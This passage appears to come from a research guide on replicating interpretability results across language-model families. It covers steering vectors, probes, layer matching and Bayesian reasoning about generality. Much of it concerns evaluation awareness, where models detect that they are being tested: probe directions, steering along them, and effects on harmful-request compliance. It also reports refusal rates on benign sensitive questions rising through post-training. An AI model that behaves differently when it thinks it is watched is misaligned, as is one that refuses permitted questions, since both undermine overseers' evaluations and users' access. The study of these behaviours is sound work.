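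*The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the full set of models. Its 26 models include Llama 3.1 8B base and Instruct, Tülu 3 8B at several stages, and OLMo 3 (in place of OLMo 2) at every stage. Zahraei and colleagues asked survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa and measured how much more often each model refused sensitive questions than harmless ones. This gap grew from SFT to DPO to RLVR in both the Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 families. In OLMo 3 32B, the refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9% to 19% to 36%. This suggests that the trend doesn't depend on the base model, but Ai2 designed both recipes, so the trend could still be specific to Ai2's post-training. Zahraei and colleagues also found a candidate internal feature behind the refusals, which appears at the DPO stage, but they report it for Tülu 3 8B only. *When Should an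 In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also follows Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 through their stages, to test when models abandon a simple rule for a richer one, but it measures the models' output probabilities, not their internal workings.

The design lacks an OLMo base with Meta's post-training, which only Meta could supply. Without it, a researcher cannot tell whether Meta's post-training would have the same effect on another base. If a mechanism is present in Llama Instruct but absent from both Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 Instruct, Meta's post-training may have created it alone or only in combination with the Llama base.

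In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two fully open models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They trained three seeds for each of the four combinations and scored them on 32 cognitive biases, such as sensitivity to how a question is framed. Models with the same base had more similar bias profiles than models with the same instruction data. The study measured behaviour, and most of the fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights, so results for mechanisms might differ. Still, the result is a reason to expect the base model to matter more than the post-training, and to be careful with any finding that rests on Llama and its descendants alone.

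A researcher who does not need Llama can replace Llama Instruct and Tülu 3 with OLMo 3 7B checkpoints, whose training is fully disclosed, including the data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 13 of these checkpoints, covering the base model and its Think, Instruct and RL-Zero descendants. Think was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models. Instruct's preference data drew on the same pool of prompts as Think's, with reasoning switched off. Because these checkpoints share one base model, they cannot show whether a mechanism depends on it, and testing that still requires Tülu 3 or another model family. A researcher who keeps the Llama pair can add Nous Hermes 3 with little extra work, since it is a third post-trained version of the same Llama base and Lambert and colleagues already compared it with their model in *Tulu 3*.

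## Repeating the measurement on the second model

The researcher repeats the same steps on OLMo, the second model, but has to determine the direction, the layer and the size of the steering vector from OLMo itself.

One example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, researchers first found a direction for it in 2025 in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which was released with weights only. Others have since looked for it in OLMo 3.

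### Finding the direction or circuit again

Since each model has its own axes, the researcher runs the same prompts through OLMo and computes a new direction from its activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, an August 2026 study by Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, did this in six models with the same 16 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair set the same task, but one tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. If $a_\ell(x)$ is the residual vector at layer $\ell$ and the last token of prompt $x$, the direction is

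$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a_\ell(x_i^{\text{user}}) - a_\ell(x_i^{\text{test}})\right), \qquad \hat{v}_\ell = \frac{v_\ell}{\|v_\ell\|}$$

Subtracting within pairs removes most of what the two prompts share, such as topic and length. The score of a new prompt is $a_\ell(x)\cdot\hat{v}_\ell$, and a low score means the prompt looks like a test. The usual measure of such a probe is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

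Finding a circuit in the second model also takes a new search. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that let a model name a country's capital after seeing a few examples. In GPT-J 6B, the combined output of two heads was nearly enough to reproduce the behaviour. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the combined output had no effect until 128 heads were included. Someone who copied only the number of heads from GPT-J, and not their positions, would still have seen no effect in Mistral.

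### Matching layers by relative depth

If the first model has $L_1$ layers and the second $L_2$, the layer to start with is

$$\ell_2 \approx \ell_1 \cdot \frac{L_2}{L_1}$$

Layer 12 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B thus corresponds to layer 24 of 64 in OLMo 3 32B.

The best evidence for this rule comes from Wolfram and Schein's *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025). They ran 2,048 web texts through 24 open-weight models and listed, for each text and layer, the ten other texts with the most similar activations. In every pair of models, these lists agreed more between layers at similar relative depths than between other layers. But the match is loose. For one text, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of their ten listed texts, although they are 31% and 48% of the way through their models.

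A single direction may not follow the general pattern. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported evaluation awareness at similar relative depths in different model families. But when Manek tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, the best layer was at a relative depth of 0.97 in the 3B model, 0.56 in the 7B and 0.02 in the 14B. The 14B model has 48 layers, so 0.02 is the first one. Manek recorded the input to each layer, so the best probe in the 14B model read only the token embeddings. It is hard to call what that probe detected awareness, because token embeddings depend on the words in the prompt and involve no processing by the model.

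Relative depth therefore predicts where the mechanism may appear in OLMo, but the researcher still has to search every layer. Layer numbering also differs between papers, as Manek counts layers from 1, while Heidari and colleagues use 0 for the embeddings.

### Scaling the steering vector

A vector of length 10 barely disturbs a residual stream whose vectors have a typical length of 200, but it swamps one where they have a length of 5. As in the steering formula given earlier, the researcher therefore scales the direction by the typical activation size at that layer, here $m_\ell$. Heidari and colleagues define it over a set $X$ of prompts, where $a_\ell^i(x)$ is the vector at token $i$ and $T_x$ is the number of tokens:

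$$m_\ell = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\left\|\frac{1}{T_x}\sum_{i=1}^{T_x} a_\ell^i(x)\right\|$$

The vector added at each token is $\alpha\, m_\ell\, \hat{v}_\ell$, so with $\alpha = -0.5$ it is half the typical size and points toward "test".

Small choices in computing $m_\ell$ change what $\alpha$ means. The paper's formula averages a prompt's vectors and then takes the length of the result, which is smaller than the average of their lengths because the vectors partly cancel. An appendix to the same paper instead describes averaging the lengths over all positions, including the padding added to shorter prompts in a batch, so the result depends on which prompts share a batch. It is safer to average the lengths over real tokens only and leave out the start token, whose huge activations in some models would inflate the average.

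Even with this scaling, models tolerate different strengths. Qwen3 32B began to return empty answers at $|\alpha| = 0.8$, while neither OLMo 3 Think model broke down at any strength tested. The researcher should try several strengths and check that the model can still do ordinary tasks at each one.

### Templates, prompts and judges

A chat template is the set of markers that a model's developer places around the user's message and before the answer. Heidari and colleagues used each model's official template and switched on reasoning mode where there was one. If the researcher used Llama's template for OLMo, OLMo would be given markers it wasn't trained on, and any difference between the two models' results could come from that alone. The start token should also follow each model's convention. Templates often include it already, so the model gets two if the tokenizer adds another.

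The prompts must be worded the same way for both models. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average, but the vectors often pointed in different directions, and on many examples steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Trying several prompt types on OLMo and keeping the one that agreed with Llama would therefore bias the comparison toward agreement.

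The same goes for whatever scores the answers. Heidari and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate, from 0 to 3, how clearly a model's text showed that it thought it was being tested. They then rescored the same material with a looser rubric from 0 to 100. These are the shares of answers that scored above zero:

| Model | Strict rubric, 0–3 | Loose rubric, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 5.4% | 3.1% |
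| Qwen3 32B | 5.3% | 3.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 3.2% | 57.6% |
| OLMo 3 32B Think | 6.1% | 59.8% |

OLMo 3 looks completely unlike Qwen3 under the loose rubric, but the two families are about the same under the strict one. The researchers read 80 answers that only the loose rubric had scored highly, and four explicitly mentioned evaluation. Most of the others contained reasoning about an assigned role or the instructions. The researchers did not compare either rubric with human ratings, which would be worth doing on a small sample from each model.

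A crude scoring method can also hide an effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether framing a harmful request as hypothetical, real or graded changed how often models complied. Of 140 effects, 21 were significant when a language model judged the answers, but only one was significant when the same answers were scored by keyword search.

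Before running OLMo, the researcher should write down the prompts, the judge and its instructions, and the result that will count as a replication. The researcher should also use the same rule on both models to set the cut-off that turns a probe score into a yes or no, although the cut-off itself can differ because the models' activations differ in scale.

### Controls

An unsteered run on the same prompts provides the baseline. It also helps to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Nayan and colleagues compared conditions using 120 harmless prompts that were byte-for-byte the same in each condition, so any difference had to come from the pipeline. The largest difference was 0.83 percentage points, or one prompt in 120.

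Adding any large vector can change what a model writes, so the researcher should also steer with random directions of the same length at the same layers. When Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct along its evaluation direction at layers 4, 9 and 15 together, the success rate of harmful requests shifted by 7.5 points. The model also became worse at telling test transcripts from real ones, by up to 0.123 AUROC, while matched random vectors had neither effect. In three other models, they steered one layer at a time, and AUROC moved by at most 0.017. If steering OLMo at a single layer changes nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that the direction has no effect in OLMo.

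Reversing the sign of $\alpha$ is an easy extra control, because a real effect should depend on the direction of steering. If the measure is a yes-or-no answer, the researcher also needs questions whose correct answer is no, since steering can make a model answer yes to every question.

### Choosing the best layer after looking

Researchers usually compute a probe's AUROC at every layer and report the highest. Some of that height is luck. With $n_1$ test prompts and $n_2$ real ones, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard error of

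$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_2 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_2}}$$

which is 0.04 for 100 of each. If 32 layers gave independent results, the highest would be about 0.58 on average, although every probe was useless. Neighbouring layers give similar results, which makes the problem smaller. But researchers often choose the token position, the sign of the direction and the steering strength in the same way, and each extra choice makes it bigger.

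This inflates agreement in particular, because if the researcher reports the luckiest layer of Llama and the luckiest layer of OLMo, both models will tend to look as if they have the mechanism. It also makes the position of the peak unreliable. Manek chose and reported the best layer on the same 400 items, so where several layers score nearly the same, chance decides which one scores highest. That may explain some of the peak's jumps between Qwen sizes.

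The researcher can avoid this problem by using three separate sets of prompts: one to compute the direction, another to choose the layer, sign and strength, and a third to measure the result once. The third set should ideally come from a different source, so that a layer cannot score well just by picking up a quirk of one benchmark. If there is too little data for three sets, the researcher can fix OLMo's layer in advance by relative depth, or average over a range of layers chosen beforehand. Random directions should go through the same search, so that the best layer of the real direction is compared with the best layer of each random one.

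Heidari and colleagues computed the direction from the 16 pairs and measured AUROC on new WildChat prompts and on MASK, an honesty benchmark. They appear to have picked the best layer from these test results, but they could have picked it on the 400 other prompts they had for setting cut-offs. Half of those were from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and half were from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

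### Evaluation awareness in six models

The six models were Qwen3 8B and 32B, OLMo 3 7B and 32B, Gemma 4 31B, and Nemotron 49B, which Nvidia built from Llama 3.3. At the best layer, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7 in every model. Heidari and colleagues repeated each test on ten samples of prompts, so luck in choosing the layer is unlikely to explain a figure that high. Their random directions had an AUROC near 0.5 at every layer, but many random directions would average 0.5 anyway, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3. Comparing the probe with each random direction at that direction's best layer would have been a more demanding test.

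At several layers, especially in OLMo, the AUROC fell below 0.5, which means the probe tended to rank real conversations as more test-like than actual tests. A probe with an AUROC of 0.3 separates the prompts as well as one with 0.7, but its reversed ranking contradicts the claim that this direction represents being tested. In Nemotron, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance after that. When the researchers averaged over all tokens instead of reading only the last one, the middle and late layers did separate the prompts, but with the sign reversed.

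A larger doubt is whether the probe detects that a prompt is a test, because WildChat and MASK prompts also differ in topic, style and length. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found that probes in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct can track the format of benchmark prompts rather than their purpose, and published a dataset that varies the two separately. On that dataset, Nayan and colleagues found that the AUROC of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's own judgements fell from 0.644 to 0.491, which is about chance level. The matched pairs that Heidari and colleagues used make it less likely that their direction tracks only format, but their test prompts can't rule this out. Running OLMo 3 on Devbunova's dataset would be a better test.

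The models seldom mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers per model on MASK, and the share with a nonzero score for such mentions ranged from 0.2% for Nemotron to 6.1% for OLMo 3 32B. They then checked whether the models mentioned being tested more on prompts that the probe ranked as more test-like. The rank correlation was below 0.19 at every layer of every model.

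If only a share $p$ of answers has a nonzero score, the highest possible correlation is about $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$, or 0.38 for 5%. The correlation of 0.19 is about half that, so it doesn't seem negligible, but comparing the probe with random directions is more informative. In four of the six models, the probe's best correlation was lower than that of the best random direction. It was higher in Qwen3 32B (0.188 against 0.134) and OLMo 3 7B (0.159 against 0.124). This is a strict test because the random figure is the highest from ten directions at every layer, so a weak relationship could still exist.

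Steering had a clearer effect. Heidari and colleagues steered the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models on 1,000 MASK prompts. Steering toward "test" raised the average score by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3 8B, 0.7 in OLMo 3 7B Think and 0.2 in OLMo 3 32B Think, from baselines below 0.1. These figures are the best results from many combinations of layer and steering strength. In Qwen3 32B, the effect varied irregularly between layers and many answers were empty.

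They report no steering results for random directions. However, pushing the opposite way raised the scores less, whereas a general disturbance should raise them about equally in both directions. A weaker push on OLMo does not explain the gap between Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B, because the strongest push was 0.8 for Qwen3 8B and at least 1.0 for OLMo. For OLMo 3 32B, they tried only about the middle third of the layers, so a layer outside that range may work better.

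| Result | Qwen3, Gemma 4, Nemotron | OLMo 3 | Does it replicate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe separates tests from real prompts | Best AUROC above 0.7 in all four | Above 0.7 in both, below 0.5 at several layers | Yes, moderately; format remains a possible explanation |
| Model mentions being tested | 0.2–5.4% of answers | 3.2% and 6.1% | It is rare everywhere; the rate depends on model and rubric |
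| Probe predicts which prompts draw a remark | At most 0.188 | At most 0.159 | No clear link in either group |
| Steering toward "test" raises the score | Up to 1.5 in Qwen3 8B, irregular in Qwen3 32B | Up to 0.7 and 0.2 | Direction of the effect yes, size no |

### The same measurements across OLMo 3's stages

With OLMo 3, the researchers could repeat everything at each stage of training. The cosine similarities given earlier mean that the directions from the SFT, DPO and Think checkpoints are within four degrees of one another, and the base model's direction is about 44 degrees from them at 7B and 34 degrees at 32B. Two unrelated directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions would typically be within about a degree of 90 degrees apart. The base model therefore already has much of the direction, SFT rotates it, and later stages barely change it.

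As before, the probe works in the base model, improves with SFT and then stays about the same. The share of answers that mention being tested also rises at SFT, from 0.5% to 3.7% at 7B and from 0.9% to 3.4% at 32B. The steering effect grows with every stage at 7B, as the abstract describes, but not at 32B. There, the base model responds most strongly, the effect shrinks after SFT, and it partly recovers in Think.

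Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) measured the mentions independently in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*. They gave each 32B checkpoint the same 444 safety prompts, eight times each, and used a single judge throughout. Mentions were rare in pretraining, common after SFT, and fell sharply with DPO before rising about 1.5-fold during RLVR. Heidari and colleagues also found the rise at SFT and a further rise between DPO and Think, but at 32B they saw no fall with DPO (3.4% before, 3.8% after). The two studies used different prompts and judges, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

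Bharadwaj and Kirk also looked at OLMo's SFT data, in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote the example answers. Of the answers to 6,735 safety prompts, 21% raised the possibility of a test. OLMo 3 probably learned at least part of this habit by imitation, so a similar rate in Qwen3 would not show that Qwen3 acquired it the same way.

### Steering methods that fail to transfer

Da Silva and colleagues tested three other steering methods on models that their inventors had not tried, up to 36 models from 14 families. One of them, DoLa, is supposed to make answers more factual. It converts the residual stream at an early layer into token probabilities, as if the model stopped there, and favours tokens whose probability has grown most by the final layer:

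$$\text{score}(x) = \log\frac{q_{\text{final}}(x)}{q_{\text{early}}(x)}$$

DoLa's inventors had reported gains in the original Llama models. The table gives accuracy on TruthfulQA questions with one correct option.

| Model | No steering | DoLa | DoLa, original scoring | No steering, constant added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
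| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

DoLa improved Llama 7B, made no difference to OLMo 7B and made Qwen 2 72B worse. Da Silva and colleagues chose the best settings for each model on the benchmark itself, which should inflate the method's scores, so the lack of improvement on OLMo is convincing.

The last two columns show the risk of copying an evaluation along with its errors. The original code added up raw scores without turning them into probabilities. The scores were all positive, so longer answers got higher totals, and on some questions the longest answer is the correct one. With that scoring, DoLa seems to improve OLMo 7B from 0.25 to 0.31, which would have looked like a successful replication. Da Silva and colleagues got a larger gain, to 0.34, by adding a constant to the unsteered model's scores.

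The other two methods are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt with a vector. A function vector is the summed average output of selected attention heads, which the researcher adds to the residual stream. A task vector is a whole residual vector from a prompt with examples, which the researcher pastes into a prompt without any. Da Silva and colleagues counted how many combinations of model and task reached at least 90% of the accuracy that five worked examples give. Function vectors reached that level in 20% of combinations with default settings and in 52% after a search over the number of heads and the strength. Task vectors reached it in 35%.

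Some of the gain from 20% to 52% is real, because models need different strengths. But eight head counts, eight strengths and 32 layers make 2,048 settings for a typical 7B model, and each test had only 50 word pairs, so some of the gain must come from picking the highest score. Measuring how much would require held-out word pairs.

Function vectors worked fairly well in both OLMo and OLMo 2 and poorly in Gemma 2 27B, so failure is not peculiar to fully open models. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' layers, heads, vocabularies and attention types and found no property that predicted which models would fail. They also suspected that a second stage of pretraining on better data had undermined DoLa by making answer probabilities jump only in late layers. But that jump already appeared in OLMo's checkpoints after 100 billion tokens, long before the second stage began.

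## How much agreement and disagreement count as evidence

After measuring the mechanism in the second model, the researcher has to decide how much the result should change their mind. They can calculate this with Bayes' rule, but the answer depends on how often mechanisms carry over from one model family to another, which nobody has measured. The numbers below are therefore only illustrative.

### A calculation with round numbers

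Suppose a researcher finds a mechanism in Llama and thinks it equally likely to be general or recipe-specific. If it is general, they expect to find it in OLMo 90% of the time. If it is specific to some part of Llama's recipe, they still expect to find it 20% of the time, because OLMo's recipe may happen to include the same part. They then find it in OLMo:

$$P(\text{general} \mid \text{found}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.82$$

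The result multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. A more sceptical researcher, who started at 20%, would end up at 53%.

Suppose that Llama and OLMo learned from much of the same web text. A mechanism that depends on that text would appear in both, so the 20% might need to be 70%. The same finding would then raise the probability that the mechanism is general from 50% to only 56%.

If the test does not find the mechanism in OLMo, the probability that the mechanism is general falls to 11%, provided the test never misses a mechanism that is present. A test that misses half of them would fail to find a general mechanism 55% of the time and a recipe-specific one 90% of the time, so the probability would fall only to 38%.

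| Result in OLMo | Chance if general | Chance if recipe-specific | Probability of generality, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found, little shared data | 0.90 | 0.20 | 82% |
| Found, much shared data | 0.90 | 0.70 | 56% |
| Not found, little shared data, reliable test | 0.10 | 0.80 | 11% |
| Not found, little shared data, test misses half | 0.55 | 0.90 | 38% |

As long as false alarms are rare, a positive result from the insensitive test is as strong evidence as one from a sensitive test. If the test misses half the cases, both probabilities are halved and their ratio stays at 4.5.

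Accuracy is often an insensitive measure of whether part of a model contributes to a task. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) gave three models with about a billion active parameters sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 is a correct continuation. Xu then disabled the five attention heads that attended most to the first date. The heads contributed in both Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, although OLMo's accuracy alone looks like a null result: it fell by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 69 in Pythia. OLMo's margin in favour of correct numbers, measured in logits (the raw scores behind the model's probabilities), started at about 5.0 and fell by 1.98. Accuracy barely changed because the remaining margin was still large enough to keep correct numbers ahead.

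Small models may have little or no accuracy to lose, as with GPT-2 on line breaks. Van der Wal and colleagues found that Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters did no better than chance on four of eight benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues had the same problem when they used small models to plan OLMo 3, so they pooled related tasks, used substitute measures and added examples. These remedies also suit a test of a mechanism. It also helps to run the test on a model of similar size that is known to have the mechanism, to see roughly how often the test misses it.

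### Why model families are not independent

Developers train their models on much the same material. Ettinger and colleagues write that OLMo 3's pretraining mix consists largely of the same types of sources as other open recipes. Nobody outside Meta or Alibaba can check how much that mix overlaps with the training data for Llama or Qwen. Nearly all the main model families are also transformers.

Post-training creates further links between models, because developers train one model on another's output. DeepSeek-R1 generated example answers for OLMo 3, and GPT-4o generated many of Tülu 3's maths problems. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into a version of Qwen 32B by training it on R1's answers. If that model and OLMo 3 Think share a mechanism for checking their own reasoning, both may have learned it from R1.

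Links between models can go back to pretraining. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports that Meta made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 and then distilling from a larger model, and that Google trained Gemma 2 2B and 9B on a larger model's predictions.

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, tried to reconstruct such relationships from what models write. They borrowed a method from population genetics, in which a context $g$ plays the part of a gene and a continuation $a$ the part of a variant of that gene. They sampled 32 continuations of each of 128 short contexts and kept the first four characters, so that models with different tokenizers could be compared. If $P_1(a \mid g)$ is how often the first model continues $g$ with $a$, the similarity of two models is

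$$S = \frac{\sum_{g,a} P_1(a \mid g)\, P_2(a \mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g,a} P_1(a \mid g)^2 \;\sum_{g,a} P_2(a \mid g)^2}}$$

An algorithm then builds a tree from the distances $-\log S$. For five descendants of Mistral 7B whose history was public, the tree matched the true one when the contexts came from mathematical text. With contexts from code, the branches were right but the root was in the wrong place.

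Yax and colleagues then extended their analysis to 111 open and 45 closed models. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom formed clear clusters, while OPT, Pythia, Falcon and GPT-3 were mixed together. They link the overlap between OPT, Pythia and one Falcon model to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplied training data for all three. This is plausible, but these are also older models of similar ability, which could make their continuations alike for other reasons. The clear clusters don't show that Llama and Qwen are independent, because the tree shows only which models are closer than others. The tree also has no root, as *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out, so it can't establish which model came from which. *LLM DNA* (2025) builds a similar tree from models' behaviour, and that tree roughly recovers the order in which models appeared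 between 2023 and 2025. A second model chosen from the same year may therefore be somewhat more similar to the first for that reason alone.

Comparing weights can show more reliably whether two models are independent, but only in the sense that their training started from separate random weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) used such tests on 210 pairs of open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. Two models trained on exactly the same data can still pass as independent, so passing does not justify the 20% in the calculation.

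Shared mistakes are another sign of common ancestry. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that two models both answered wrongly. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer added about 7 percentage points to agreement and a shared architecture about 8. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection.

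Random choice is too low a baseline, however, because some wrong answers are tempting and people who had never met would often choose the same ones. A similar problem affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, which produces part of the correlation. These studies make independence hard to defend, but they don't show how much of the agreement comes from shared data.

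### What a count of families supports

Researchers often back a claim of generality with the number of families in which they found the mechanism. Suppose a share $p$ of all families would show it. The chance that $n$ randomly drawn families all show it is $p^n$, and values of $p$ for which this is below 5% fit the result poorly. The 95% lower bound on the share is therefore

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

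| Families tested, all agreeing | Lower bound on the share |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

The family in which the researcher discovered the mechanism doesn't count, because its result could not have been negative. A discovery in Llama that holds up in OLMo and Pythia therefore has $n = 2$. A single exception also lowers the bound considerably, to 61% if nine families out of ten agree.

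These figures assume independent random draws. As Trott observed, the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, and no formula repairs that. For dependence there is a rough correction from survey statistics. If the results for any two families have a correlation $\rho$, then $n$ families are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.3$, ten families are worth 2.7 and the bound drops from 74% to 33%. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3, for a bound of 41%. The value of 0.3 is a guess, but the formula shows why one more family with very different data is worth more than several similar ones. OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Olmo Hybrid together count as little more than one.

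### Seed variation as the yardstick

Changing the random seed is about the smallest possible change to a training run, so the variation it produces is a natural baseline for comparing models. If two runs of the same recipe differ as much as Llama and OLMo do, differences in recipe aren't needed to explain the difference between Llama and OLMo.

Individual neurons vary greatly between models trained from different random seeds. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in seed. For each MLP neuron in one model, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activity over 100 million tokens correlated with it most closely. They then subtracted the best correlation they could get after randomly rotating the other model's activations, which scrambles the individual neurons but keeps the information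 in the layer. In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5 on average. The figures for GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M were 4.2% and 1.3%.

Most neurons in GPT-2 medium would thus have no close counterpart if somebody retrained the model. The neurons that do recur are usually easy to interpret, so one that a researcher found worth reporting has a better than 1.3% chance of recurring. But if a Llama neuron is missing from OLMo, that alone is no reason to think the difference in training recipes is the cause.

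The percentage also depends heavily on the cut-off. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, found that 11.3% of neurons in GPT-2 small recurred with a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6. They also report that switching off the recurring neurons changed the model's predictions far more than switching off all the others. If this holds up, the shared neurons account for much of the model's computation. The result is surprising because the others make up about 95% of the MLP neurons, so it is worth replicating.

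Other measures vary less between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues found that Pythia models of the same size but different seeds reached similar accuracy, and that probes for grammar, sentiment and topic developed similarly, even though the models agreed only moderately on individual answers. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), four small models with different seeds developed the same large-scale structure, but one step in its formation occurred in only two of them.

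The yardstick therefore has to come from the same measure as the comparison. Suppose the strength of a mechanism has mean $\bar{M}$ and standard deviation $s$ over $k$ seeds of one recipe. A single model $B$ from another recipe stands out, at the usual 5% level, if

$$|M_B - \bar{M}| > t_{k-1}\, s\, \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{k}}$$

where $t_{k-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution. With ten seeds, the gap has to exceed 2.4 standard deviations. With four, it has to exceed 3.6, and with one there is no standard deviation to use.

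PolyPythias has enough seeds for this, but only in small models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten Llama-2-style 7B models that another group trained with different seeds, but that group has not released them. Anyone comparing Llama 3.1 8B with OLMo 2 7B therefore has to rely on seed-to-seed variation measured in much smaller models, so they should look for a gap well above the minimum.

### Agreement on presence, ranking and size

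Two models can share a mechanism that matters more in one than in the other. Xu tested the same three models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. The third model, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. Xu disabled four types of attention head, one type at a time. Name-mover heads attend from the end of the sentence to the right name, and S-inhibition heads attend to the repeated name, which is wrong, and suppress it. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

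| Model | Accuracy before | Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Name-movers | S-inhibition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | −1 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −3 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | +26 | −1 | −18 | +1 |

The type of head that matters most differs across the three models. It is previous-token heads in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name-movers in OLMoE. OLMo and OLMoE differ even though the same developer trained them on similar web data, so models with a common origin don't necessarily produce the same finding.

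The table gives much stronger support to the weaker claim that S-inhibition heads contribute. Disabling them lowered accuracy by almost the same amount in Pythia and OLMo, and by far more than disabling random heads in the same layers. In OLMoE, accuracy did not fall, but the right name's lead over the wrong one shrank from 3.95 to 0.95 logits. All three models rely on these heads, but to different degrees.

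Xu compares four tasks across three models and concludes that no two of the 12 task-model combinations share a leading head type with a similar effect, which is slightly too strong. In one task, the models read where two people live and then recall one person's city. Disabling previous-token heads had the largest effect in both OLMo and OLMoE, cutting accuracy by 32 points from 79% in OLMo and by 38 points from 91% in OLMoE, or about two-fifths in each case. The study also has only one seed per model, so some of the differences in ranking could be due to chance.

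Other evidence suggests that rankings can carry over even where locations do not. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Coder 7B with DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on 58 Python and 57 Rust constructs, such as loops and imports. For each construct, Wilam found the MLP neurons that were active in all the prompts that used it, then removed those that were also active when the keyword merely appeared in a comment, a string or a variable name. The remaining fraction indicates how much of the circuitry responds to the construct itself.

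Construct rankings were similar in the two models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. Sizes matched less closely, with Rust constructs averaging 2.9 times the fraction of neurons of Python constructs in Qwen and 2.1 times in DeepSeek. Locations did not match, even in relative depth. The fraction peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. Some of this gap may come from the method, because Wilam counted a neuron as active above the same fixed value in every layer of both models, although typical activations differ between layers and models. This should affect the rankings less.

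Vicidomini compared truth directions in 14 models of up to 3 billion parameters. In each model, Vicidomini found a separate direction for each of 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer, and calculated how similar every pair of directions was. The resulting tables of similarities can be compared between models without aligning their activation spaces.

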